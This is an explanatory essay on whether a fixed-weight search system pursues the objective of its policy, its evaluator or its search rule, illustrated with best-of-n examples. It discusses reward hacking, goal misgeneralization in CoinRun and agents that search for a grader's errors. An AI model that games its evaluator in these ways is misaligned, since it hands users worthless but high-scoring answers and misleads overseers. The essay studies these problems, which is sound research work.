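# Whose objective a fixed-weight AI system pursues: the policy's, the evaluator's or the search procedure's

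## The question and the parts of a system that searches

Many AI systems produce several candidate answers, moves or plans, score each one, and return the one with the best score. A chess program explores lines of play, rates the positions they lead to, and picks the move whose line ends best. Language models can work the same way, with a second program grading several drafts and the user seeing only the highest-scoring one. In either case, an operator can get higher scores without retraining by using more computation on each output. A fixed-weight system is an AI system whose trained parameters, or weights, do not change while people use it.

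Giving a system more computation for search usually improves its answers. Past some point, though, the answers can get worse by the standard the designers cared about, even as their scores keep rising. The same system then seems to pursue one goal when it searches a little and another when it searches a lot. Its goal may have changed, or it may only have become better at pursuing a goal it had from the start, which people had mistaken for a different one. People disagree about which explanation is right, partly because they disagree about which part of the system a goal would belong to and what it means to have a goal.

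### The parts of best-of-n

The simplest system with this structure is best-of-n sampling, as defined in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026). A language model independently writes n answers to the same prompt. A second program gives each answer a numerical score, and the system returns the answer with the highest score.

The policy is the component that writes the answers. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the policy as π(y|x), the probability of producing answer y given prompt x. A policy is therefore a distribution over answers. Drawing more than one answer to the same prompt is useful only because the answers can differ.

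The evaluator assigns the scores. It may be a reward model, which is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or a verifier, which runs submitted code or checks a final number. In a chess program, it is the function that rates positions. A reward model's scores carry less information than their precision suggests because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the usual training method fits only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score would therefore leave the fit unchanged.

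The search procedure is the rule for generating, comparing and selecting candidates. In best-of-n, the rule is simply to draw n candidates and keep the highest-scoring one, and it contains no information about what a good answer looks like. Beam search and tree search are more elaborate rules of the same kind. Beam search keeps a few promising partial answers and extends each of them, while tree search explores branching sequences of moves.

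The budget is the computation used to produce one output. In best-of-n it is n; in other methods it may be the width of the beam, the depth of the tree or the length of a model's written reasoning. The system can also set the budget as it runs. Jacobson and colleagues propose a method that draws a first batch of answers, then draws a second only if the best score so far is below a threshold. The threshold falls when the first batch was slow to arrive, so the method tends to draw fewer answers when the server is busy.

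The remaining part is the intended task, which is what the designers wanted the system to achieve. Liu and colleagues write u(x, y) for the true usefulness of an answer, which nobody observes directly, and r̂(x, y) for the score the evaluator gives it. The two differ by an error ε, so u = r̂ + ε. These systems are puzzling mainly because of how search affects this error.

### An example with three kinds of answer

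Suppose a policy can give three kinds of answer to a question. With probability 0.899 it gives an ordinary answer, which has a true value of 1 and which the evaluator scores at 1. With probability 0.1 it gives a good answer, with a true value of 2 and a score of 2. With probability 0.001 it gives an overrated answer, with a true value of 0 but a score of 3. This might be a confident proof with a hidden error.

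Now draw n answers and return the one with the highest score. Nothing outscores an overrated answer, so the system returns one whenever at least one of the n draws is overrated. Each draw avoids that with probability 0.999, and all n avoid it with probability 0.999^n, which makes the chance of returning an overrated answer 1 − 0.999^n. The system returns an ordinary answer only if every single draw was ordinary, and the chance of that is 0.899^n. Good answers take up the remainder, 0.999^n − 0.899^n. Weighting each chance by the value or the score gives

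expected true value = 2 × 0.999^n − 0.899^n

expected score = 3 − 0.999^n − 0.899^n

| Draws (n) | Returns an ordinary answer | Returns a good answer | Returns an overrated answer | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 34.5% | 64.5% | 1.0% | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| 40 | 1.4% | 94.7% | 3.9% | 2.03 | 1.91 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 2.10 | 1.81 |
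| 1,000 | practically never | 36.8% | 63.2% | 2.63 | 0.74 |

Each row is in effect a new distribution over answers, made from the policy's own distribution by selection alone. The expected score can only rise as n grows, because both terms subtracted from 3 shrink. The true value rises and then falls because its two terms shrink at very different speeds. Over the first few dozen draws, 0.899^n shrinks quickly, ordinary answers disappear, and the true value rises. After that, the slow decline of 0.999^n lowers it. The true value peaks at n = 38, and from n = 599 onward the system does worse than it would by returning its first draft. Overoptimization is the range of budgets in which the score still rises while success at the intended task falls, which here means every budget above 38.

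By ordinary standards, this evaluator is very accurate. It gives exactly the right score to 999 of every 1,000 answers the policy writes, and it would probably pass a test on random drafts. Yet at n = 1,000, it has misjudged 63% of the answers that reach the user. Liu and colleagues make the general point that average error is the wrong measure once something selects answers by their scores, because selection favors the answers the evaluator overrates most.

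*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes the case where answers are either correct or incorrect and scores vary continuously. Going from one draw to two improves accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. For large n, the paper compares the best-scoring correct answer with the best-scoring incorrect one, so accuracy depends on which group reaches further into the highest scores. In the three-answer example, if only good answers count as correct, a good answer outscores a random other answer 899 times in 900, but the overrated kind still has the top score. Accuracy therefore rises at first and eventually approaches zero as n grows.

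The two conditions can combine in four ways. Accuracy may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then recover, or rise and then fall. Yano and colleagues call only the last "reward hacking". *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same four patterns for the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the rise and fall in a real system, using best-of-n on a set of school mathematics problems.

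When scores follow bell curves, Yano and colleagues get the rise and fall whenever correct answers have the higher average score and incorrect answers have the wider spread. They also estimate the budget at which the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ is an average score, σ a standard deviation, and the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong. (It is a rough estimate of the crossover, and the budget with the best accuracy may differ from it.) The exponential makes it very sensitive. Let correct answers score one point higher on average. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is larger by half a point, the crossover comes at about 7 draws. If it is larger by a quarter of a point, it comes at about 3,000. Two systems that look nearly identical in a test at small budgets can be that far apart, and someone who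 tests the second only up to a few hundred draws could easily conclude that it just gets better.

### What the numbers leave open

Raising n from 40 to 1,000 changes which objective the system appears to pursue, even though the policy's weights, the scores the evaluator gives each answer and the rule of returning the top-scoring answer all stay the same. At n = 40, about 95 in 100 returned answers are good, so an observer who sees only outputs would probably conclude that the system pursues quality and occasionally fails. At n = 1,000, most returned answers are worthless but have top scores, and the observer would probably conclude that the system pursues the score.

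Perhaps, then, the goal changed. That fits the two observations, and the ordinary idea of a goal doesn't rule out change without retraining. But the goal would then depend on a number in a settings file, and in a system like the one Jacobson and colleagues propose, it could depend on how busy the server was. Few people would want to say that a system's goal switches from quality at peak hours to high marks at night.

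Another description is that the system pursued the score all along and has become better at getting it, since the expected score rose from 2.03 to 2.63. Good answers at n = 40 were a by-product, because the highest-scoring of 40 draws is usually a good answer. This description is simple because one goal explains every row of the table. But it also makes a long run of excellent behaviour a kind of accident, and the same would be true of any best-of-n system whose evaluator makes mistakes, however rare.

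Another reading is that the system was pursuing quality all along and has become worse at achieving it because its evaluator is a faulty instrument. A navigator who steers by a bad compass does not want to go where it leads, even though a longer voyage ends further off course. But if every failure counts as a fault in the instruments, we can keep attributing the same goal to a system however often it fails. At n = 1,000, this system returns something worthless nearly two times in three, and more effort makes the results worse.

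All three descriptions are consistent with every figure in the table, so the table can't show which is right. They differ on what would count as a repair. Suppose an engineer corrects the evaluator so that overrated answers score 0. From then on, more draws only help, and the true value rises toward 2. The correction is a repair if the system was pursuing quality, but it changes the system's objective if the system was pursuing the score.

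The same problem arises outside toy examples. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it, and how to tell one goal from a slightly more specific one, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. "Return good answers" and "return high-scoring answers" are similarly close, since the evaluator misjudges one draft in a thousand. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The three-answer example doesn't support so strong a claim, because the difficulty there is that the table contains too little information, and other evidence might help.

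Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, agree at least that no established method for attributing goals exists, and they point out that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. One of their own tests illustrates the difficulty. A language model had to steer through a small grid to a target square, and some grids contained a key with no door to open. The model nearly always reached the target, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went toward the key. This could mean that the key was a minor second goal, or that it was a distraction the model was not skilled enough to ignore.

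### Three accounts of having a goal

None of this requires the machine to have a mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats "goal" as a less loaded counterpart of "desire" and allows that a thermostat has the goal that the room be at 70 degrees. There are three main accounts of what determines which goal a thermostat, or a best-of-n system, has.

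On the behavioural account, a system has the goal that best explains and predicts what it does. The classic source is Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which argues that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent that has them. A chess computer qualifies because assuming that it wants to keep its rook gives its user predictions that would be hard to get otherwise. A lectern does not qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts only what everyone already knew. Dennett insists that the success of such predictions is an objective fact, but accepts that two rival interpretations may sometimes do about equally well, with no further fact to settle which is right.

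On the representational account, a system's goal is the one encoded in it that guides its choices, whatever its outward behaviour suggests. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that a goal has to combine with new knowledge. They cite a standard test in which experimenters move the water in a maze and see whether a rat, after minimal training, stops going to the old spot. If it stops, the experimenters take that as evidence of a goal, while persistence would suggest a habit.

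The design-intent account holds that a system has the goal it was made, or selected, to serve. It borrows from the philosophy of artifacts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys. Karen Neander holds that a thing has a function if a designer selects it for an effect and believes or hopes it will have that effect. Ruth Millikan bases a thing's function mostly on its history of selection, but on the maker's intention if it is a new invention. On Millikan's theory, a can opener that cannot open cans is still supposed to open them. The account is attractive here mainly because it allows for malfunction, so one can say that the system at n = 1,000 is broken. Hubinger and colleagues would object to the word "goal". They call what a system is optimized to do its "purpose", and keep "goal" for what the system itself optimizes for, if anything.

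These accounts concern what having a goal consists in, which is a separate question from whether the goal lies in the policy, the evaluator or the search procedure. Two people can both hold the representational account and still disagree about where the goal lies. One may point to the evaluator, which contains an explicit scoring function, and the other to the policy, a large network that may encode aims nobody wrote down. Even applying the definition that Hubinger and colleagues give depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If "the system" means the policy alone, the scoring function is outside it. If it means the whole assembly, the system is an optimizer by construction, because it contains the scoring function and runs a search over it.

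The behavioural account's answer also depends on which part of the system it is applied to. If it is applied to the policy alone, it predicts ordinary answers nine times in ten and gives little reason to say that the policy pursues quality or high scores. It gives a very different picture when applied to the assembly with a large search budget. A design-intent theorist has to choose whose intent counts, because the evaluator's makers built it to measure quality, the search rule was meant to find high scores, and the company selling the product wanted useful answers. The assembly's effective objective is whatever the assembly as a whole is correctly said to pursue, and naming one means taking a side on both questions.

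## The view that the objective belongs to the policy

In a best-of-n system, only the policy writes answers; the other parts score them and discard all but one. If an aim shaped an answer, it presumably did so while the policy was writing, so the policy is the natural first place to look for the system's objective.

The case for this view gets stronger when the number of drafts, n, changes. Training adjusts a network's weights until it tends to write some answers and avoid others, and those tendencies do not change once training ends. Raising n from 40 to 1,000 does not alter them. The same process produces the seventeenth draft whether the system goes on to draw 23 more or 983 more. Someone who holds this view can therefore say that the objective stayed the same because nothing changed that could have an objective.

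### What selection can do

The policy also limits what selection can achieve. Best-of-n can return an answer y only if y is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n × π(y), where π(y) is the probability that a single draw is y. Selection can therefore make an answer at most n times as likely as it was, and it never returns an answer with zero probability, however large n is and however highly the evaluator would score it. In the three-answer example, where one draw in a thousand is overrated, the chance of returning an overrated answer at n = 40 is at most 4%, and the actual figure is 3.9%.

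This limit rules out very few answers, because the policy gives some probability to practically every string, including many that nobody would call its aim. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the usual formula for turning a network's outputs into token probabilities never gives exactly zero. The practical limit is the number of draws needed to get an answer. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in 1,000 draws. When an answer does have zero probability, it is usually because the sampling program, which is not part of the weights, discards unlikely tokens before it draws.

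### Turner's argument about reward

Developers often train a policy with a reward model, sometimes the same one that later scores its drafts. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument against inferring from this training that the policy must have adopted the evaluator's objective. If it had, there would be little left to dispute about whose objective the system pursues.

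In Turner's account, a learning algorithm uses reward to change the weights so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the suggestion of pleasure. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each update strengthens the computations running at that moment, which concern trash and cans. If the robot later works out that the button changes its weights, it could press the button itself. But its training has not strengthened decisions made in order to get the button pressed, and Turner sees no reason to expect it to start making them.

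Turner argues that training can select policies for getting a lot of reward without producing policies that pursue it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at genetic fitness. Selection for reward is also equally selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, then training favors "reach the red thing" as strongly as "get reward".

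*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a clear case of this kind. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies and obstacles. It had learned to go right, even though all its reward had come from coins. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The networks were small by today's standards, and the experiment shows that a learned objective can differ from the reward, but not that it usually does.

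Turner's claim is also narrower than the essay's title suggests. A note that Turner added in September 2023 restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from reward without learning a model of the world to plan with. (Langosco and colleagues used one of these, PPO.) Turner leaves open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model, as it does for most of the policies at issue here. Turner also allows that some agents may come to want reward, but denies that this is the default.

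Commenters on the essay disputed the claim even within that scope. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued that once a system understands its situation well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will outperform one of trying to do the task, so gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, should favor the first. Lukas Finnveden added that when human raters set the reward, a model can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like, so the pressure need not depend on rare, dramatic opportunities to cheat. Steve Byrnes preferred a softer version of Turner's thesis, that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward, because the reward and the task occur together early in training and an agent may come to want either or both.

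The softer version is enough for the policy view, which requires only that a policy's aim could differ from the score. Christiano's objection still matters because, if it is right, the gap between the two will close as models get better at understanding how people train them. Only experiments can settle whether current models act on beliefs about their grader.

This view is harder to apply to planning systems. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi, has a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and it searches a tree of continuations before each move. Critics of Turner's thesis say that reward is plainly the target of such a system. The more it searches, the more lines of play reach an actual win or loss, and the less any errors in the network's estimates matter. They point out that programs of this type will give up pieces or territory while ahead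 if that makes victory more certain, because a larger win earns no extra reward. Turner disagrees because he thinks such a system relies mostly on its learned estimates. Reward shaped those estimates in training, but they may track something that was only correlated with reward at the time, such as capturing pieces.

Both sides could be right, depending on the amount of search. A shallow search depends heavily on the learned estimates, while an exhaustive one depends only on the rules of the game. Neither answer helps the policy view much, since in both cases something other than the policy's initial output determines the move. Turner's argument doesn't apply to agents built to maximize an evaluation, whether or not it holds for other agents.

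### A one-in-a-thousand answer

Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, even if it doesn't represent reward internally. The same test can be applied to the three-answer example by replacing reward with the evaluator's score. The policy alone does not qualify, because it writes good answers a hundred times as often as overrated ones. The whole assembly does, since it returns an overrated answer whenever the drafts include both kinds. So even if Turner is right about the policy, the assembly is still the kind of optimizer that Turner doesn't expect training to produce.

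The policy view is hardest to defend at n = 1,000, where 63% of returned answers are of a type that the policy writes once in a thousand tries. A defender can reply that the policy wrote every one of them, but writing something is weak evidence of aiming at it. Similarly, a newspaper will be sensationalist if its editor prints only the most lurid of each reporter's thousand drafts, even if the reporters rarely write that way.

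The policy's probabilities still matter a great deal. If it wrote overrated answers once in a million tries instead of once in a thousand, the system at n = 1,000 would return them about 0.1% of the time. But if the policy stayed the same and the evaluator ranked ordinary answers highest, the system would almost always return an ordinary answer. Predicting the output at n = 1,000 therefore requires knowing how the evaluator ranks answers as well as how likely the policy is to write them.

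The behavioural account gives different answers for the policy and the assembly, and choosing between them means deciding what counts as an action. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a version called interpretationism, on which a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote. If every draft counts as an action, 999 of the policy's thousand actions promote nothing, because nobody sees them. If only the returned answer counts, the actions belong to the assembly.

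A defender can fall back on the claim that the policy has an objective but the assembly does not, because the assembly is just a policy with an unfortunate filter attached. This position is consistent and fits the representational account fairly well, since what happens to a draft later doesn't change what the network encodes while writing it. It is harder to defend on the behavioural account, because at large budgets the policy's objective no longer predicts most of what users receive.

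### Whether the weights are the system

Inferring "same goal" from "same weights" requires the premise that the weights alone determine the goal. People often assume this without noticing, by using "the system" to mean the network.

Taken literally, the weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it, and the program has settings of its own. One of them is the temperature, T, which sharpens or flattens the network's probabilities. It replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that each of the three kinds of answer is a single token, and that an operator lowers T from 1 to 0.5. Every probability is then squared before rescaling:

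| Temperature | Overrated answers, per draw | Good answers, per draw | Overrated answers returned at n = 1,000 | Good answers returned at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 820,000 | 1.2% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With the same weights, evaluator and n, the change in temperature turns a system that mostly returned worthless answers into one that almost always returns good ones. The effect would be less clear-cut in a real system, where answers run to many tokens and the temperature acts on each token separately. A defender can correctly point out that the policy's ranking is the same at both temperatures, with ordinary answers the most likely and overrated ones the least. But knowing that ranking lets us predict much less about what the system will do than we would expect from knowing its "goal".

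One file of weights can also contain more than one candidate for the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with a reward for collecting coins. Each agent had a policy network, which chose the moves, and a value network, which estimated future reward, both built on a shared network that processed the image. After training, the value network gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin had no discernible effect on them. The researchers then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The estimates peaked just before the wall, so an agent seeking the highest estimate would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases, the policy moved the agent right, straight through the wall.

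In this type of agent, the value network helps with training but has no part in choosing moves, which is why the behaviour followed the policy. A programmer could add a search that looks ahead and picks moves leading to high value estimates. That agent would probably stop at the wall. Both agents would have the same weights, so the code would determine which of the two learned preferences drove the behaviour.

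The prompt also makes a difference. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) observes that a language model told to play a villain immediately reverses its apparent beliefs. Someone who ties goals to weights can reply that the weights fix a goal for each prompt. The goal then depends on both the weights and the prompt, and it is hard to see why it should depend on the prompt but not on the temperature or n.

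A wider boundary includes the code around the model. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats an agent as a language model inside a scaffold of prompts, memory modules, retrieval and tools, and notes that the model keeps no state of its own. The paper warns that such an agent can pass a test of whether it recalls facts about its identity and still fail to act on them, so asking the model about its aims would be a poor way to learn the aims of the whole agent. In a best-of-n system, this boundary includes the evaluator, the search rule and n, so the goal depends on settings. That seemed absurd when a busy server appeared to switch a system's goal, but the temperature example showed that the policy's behavior also depends on settings, so this is no longer a reason to prefer the weights.

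The right boundary depends on what someone wants to predict. A developer who plans to reuse a policy in another product should care about the policy's own tendencies, so "same weights, same goal" may be good advice for them. An operator who runs the assembly should care about what the assembly returns, so they can't rely on that advice.

### Conversations as the unit

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers draws the boundary elsewhere. He says that a person chatting with a language model is talking to a virtual entity tied to that one conversation. This entity has "quasi-desires", meaning that its behaviour makes sense as the behaviour of something with desires. Chalmers sets this standard low on purpose, and in a passage that Congdon quotes, he says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map meets it.

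In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out Chalmers's three reasons for rejecting the model itself. A model is an abstract object that could exist without anyone ever running it, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The second reason won't trouble people who attribute goals to the weights, since they do so because the weights stay fixed. The third is more damaging, because it suggests that the weights have no single goal.

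Chalmers then rejects two other candidates. The first is a piece of hardware, which he rejects because a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. The second is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. He rejects this because some services switch models partway through a chat, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. That leaves what Chalmers calls a thread, a series of running instances in which each one receives the conversation history from the previous one.

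Beckmann and Butlin reply that switching models loses more than Chalmers acknowledges. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token and reuses them later. A different model can't use those results, so it has to reread the transcript and compute its own. In an experiment they cite, Claude, Anthropic's language model, had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature representing "rabbit" became active inside the network before Claude began the second line, and it guided the words that followed. If another model took over after "His hunger", the thread would continue, but the transcript would contain no trace of the planned rhyme, and the new model might end the line with "habit" instead. This is a strong objection to locating goals in the thread, since a plan is much closer to a goal than most of what a transcript preserves. Beckmann and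 Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread, which brings the weights back in as one part of the unit.

Their own experiment shows that the weights and the text don't fully determine which character a model presents. They started with an open model, Qwen 3 32B, in a conversation that had led it to describe itself as conscious. They then altered some of the stored results from its earlier turns by about 15%, leaving the weights and the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered version called itself a language model every time. The experiment was small, and it measured self-description, which may or may not go along with goals.

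Beckmann and Butlin also describe a view close to the policy view. On their "model-persona" view, a mind is the set of mechanisms active in a model whenever it adopts a particular stable character, so the same helpful assistant can be present in thousands of conversations at once. If training left a model with only one such character, the model would have only one mind. They admit that, on this view, conversations with no shared memories can belong to a single mind, and that the view depends on characters having natural boundaries inside the network, for which the evidence is partial.

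Others would draw the boundary outside the machine. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the character a user talks to emerges from the exchange, as the user and the model each try to predict the other. On this view, several models could sustain one character. Keeling and Street are answering Jonathan Birch, who holds that the lasting partner in a chat is an illusion, because each step is a separate event that may run in a different data centre. Congdon would count the weights, the context and the inference algorithm together, and the inference algorithm could plausibly include a search procedure.

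None of these proposals was designed for best-of-n, but conversations do weaken the claim that an outside scorer only filters the policy's outputs. In a chat that uses best-of-n at every turn, the highest-scoring answer becomes part of the prompt for the policy's next drafts, so the evaluator helps determine that prompt. If the evaluator scores flattery highly, the second round of drafts follows a flattering first answer and may well be more flattering even before selection. This can happen although the policy's weights, and the probability it assigns to each answer given each prompt, stay the same.

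## The view that the objective belongs to the evaluator

In a best-of-n system, the evaluator ranks the answers but doesn't write them, and its ranking matters more as n grows. When n is large enough, the ranking almost alone determines what kind of answer users receive. People who attribute the objective to the evaluator start from this fact.

### The limit argument

Let q be the probability that a single draft gets the highest score of any answer the policy can write. The chance that all n drafts miss that score is (1 − q)^n. If q is above zero, this chance shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the system becomes nearly certain to return a top-scoring answer. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/q drafts, which is about 3,000 in the three-answer example, where q is 0.001.

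The policy's probabilities affect how soon the system finds a top-scoring answer and which one it tends to return if several tie. But two policies that can write the same answers will end up at the same top score if they share an evaluator, even if their probabilities differ. Keeping the policy but changing the evaluator can lead to a very different answer. On this view, the evaluator's ranking was therefore the system's goal throughout, and a small budget hid this because the drafts seldom included the highest-ranking answers.

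We can also measure the evaluator's influence for ordinary numbers of drafts. We can rank every answer the policy might write by score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a random draft scores below it. The best of n drafts falls below percentile u only if all n drafts do, which happens with probability u^n. The returned answer's average percentile is therefore n/(n + 1), for any policy and any evaluator, as long as no two answers tie. The returned answer is also equally likely to be any of the n drafts, so using the evaluator instead of returning the first draft changes the output (n − 1)/n of the time.

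| Draws (n) | Average score percentile of the returned answer | How often the evaluator changes the output | KL divergence from the policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | never | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 91% | 90% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 5.91 |

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n without ties, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n (natural logarithm), so it too depends only on n.

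Only the order of the scores matters here. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by a positive constant does not change which answer best-of-n chooses. The goal that the limit argument finds is therefore an ordering of answers, which does not specify how much better one answer is than another.

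### Why the representational account fits

On the representational account, a system's goal is whatever is encoded in it and guides its choices. The evaluator's score fits this description unusually well. The system computes a score for each draft and returns the draft with the highest. An engineer can predict the choice with certainty by reading the scores, and can change it by raising another draft's score above the rest. Engineers have no comparably simple way to read or change any aims that the policy may encode in its weights.

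The more plausible version of this view is that the whole system pursues an objective and the evaluator determines which one. Determining the objective doesn't make the evaluator an agent, because a reward model on its own does nothing with its scores.

The view also takes the score at face value and doesn't settle whether it represents something else, as a thermometer reading represents a temperature. Sriraman and Block write that best-of-n "simply pretends" that the score is the true reward. No component of the assembly tracks any difference between the two.

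### Agents that aim at a grade

Alex Turner, who argued that training on reward need not produce a policy that pursues reward, has also discussed agents that do aim at good evaluations. Such an agent has an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which predicts what each plan would lead to and rates the plan. The actor tries to find plans that the grader will rate highly.

Turner compares an agent that values diamonds with one that aims for high ratings from a diamond grader. The first tries to make diamonds. The second would do equally well, by its own standard, with a plan that makes no diamonds but causes the grader to predict a great many. Turner expects more search to make this problem worse, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and one badly overrated plan can outscore all the sound ones. Turner thinks flaws in direct values do less harm. If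 an agent's tendency to adjust its plans toward more diamonds is a little weak, it may make fewer diamonds, but no part of it searches for ways to exploit the weakness. When an agent's actor searches for its grader's errors, one part of the agent is working against another.

Critics question that last claim, arguing that an agent works against itself only if it has a standard by which its grader can be wrong. Their example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI's reward signal comes from outside, and AIXI has no other standard by which the signal could be mistaken, so ignoring it wouldn't get AIXI more of what it aims at. One of Turner's defenders conceded this point.

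The critics also doubt that direct values avoid the problem. Someone training an agent to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds, or for the thought that it is making pretty, transparent rocks. The agent could then pursue the wrong thing with all its ability, and perhaps fill the world with clear quartz. They add that a grader only has to be good enough that the agent can't find and exploit its errors. Turner's side replies that training errors can affect both kinds of agent, but only the agent that aims at a grade has a reason to look for more errors.

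Like AIXI, best-of-n has no second standard, so on the evaluator view a system that returns an overrated answer at n = 1,000 is doing what it does at every other budget, not tricking itself. But unlike Turner's actor, best-of-n has no part that looks for the evaluator's errors. The policy writes the same drafts whatever the evaluator would reward, and selection finds the few that happen to be overrated. This makes best-of-n a weaker example of aiming at a grade than Turner had in mind, though the user may not notice the difference.

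Turner's critics also considered agents that think of only two or three plans and pick the best. They did not see this as inherently safe, because its safety depends on where the plans come from. The three-answer example supports them. At n = 3, it returns an overrated answer only about 0.3% of the time, but only because the policy rarely writes one.

### Measured rises and falls

The fall in quality at large budgets also occurs in real systems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported an early case. The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, and used two 6-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, one as the policy and the other as the verifier. The policy wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the verifier learned to predict which ones reached the right final answer. On test problems, accuracy improved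 as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall.

Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a large search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Their training method made this likely, because it labelled any solution that reached the right number as correct, even if the reasoning was faulty. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a much larger policy, and suspected that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse heuristics.

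Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and defined the true reward. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained evaluators of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. For best-of-n, the true reward R, measured from its level at n = 1, followed a simple formula:

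R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the evaluator. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The number of drafts grows much faster than the divergence. If quality peaked at 19 drafts (2 nats), for instance, the system would still do better than its first draft until about 8,100 drafts (8 nats). An operator could therefore use a hundred times the best number of drafts and still see an improvement over a single draft.

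Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters under the same evaluator. The larger policy gained less from selection, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, which in best-of-n means almost the same number of drafts. The gap between score and true reward was also nearly the same. On the evaluator view, changing the policy doesn't change the goal, so we would expect these similarities. But two policies from the same family are weak evidence, and the three-answer example shows that the peak can move far if a policy writes overrated answers more or less often.

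More recent experiments show how severe the fall can be. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model called OASST chose among them. As a remedy, the researchers trained a second network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. This network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so a large error suggests that the reward model may be unreliable there. The system can subtract this error from the reward model's score, or select by the error alone.

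| Question set | Best accuracy at any budget, score only | Accuracy at 512 drafts, score only | At 512 drafts, score minus error | At 512 drafts, lowest error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

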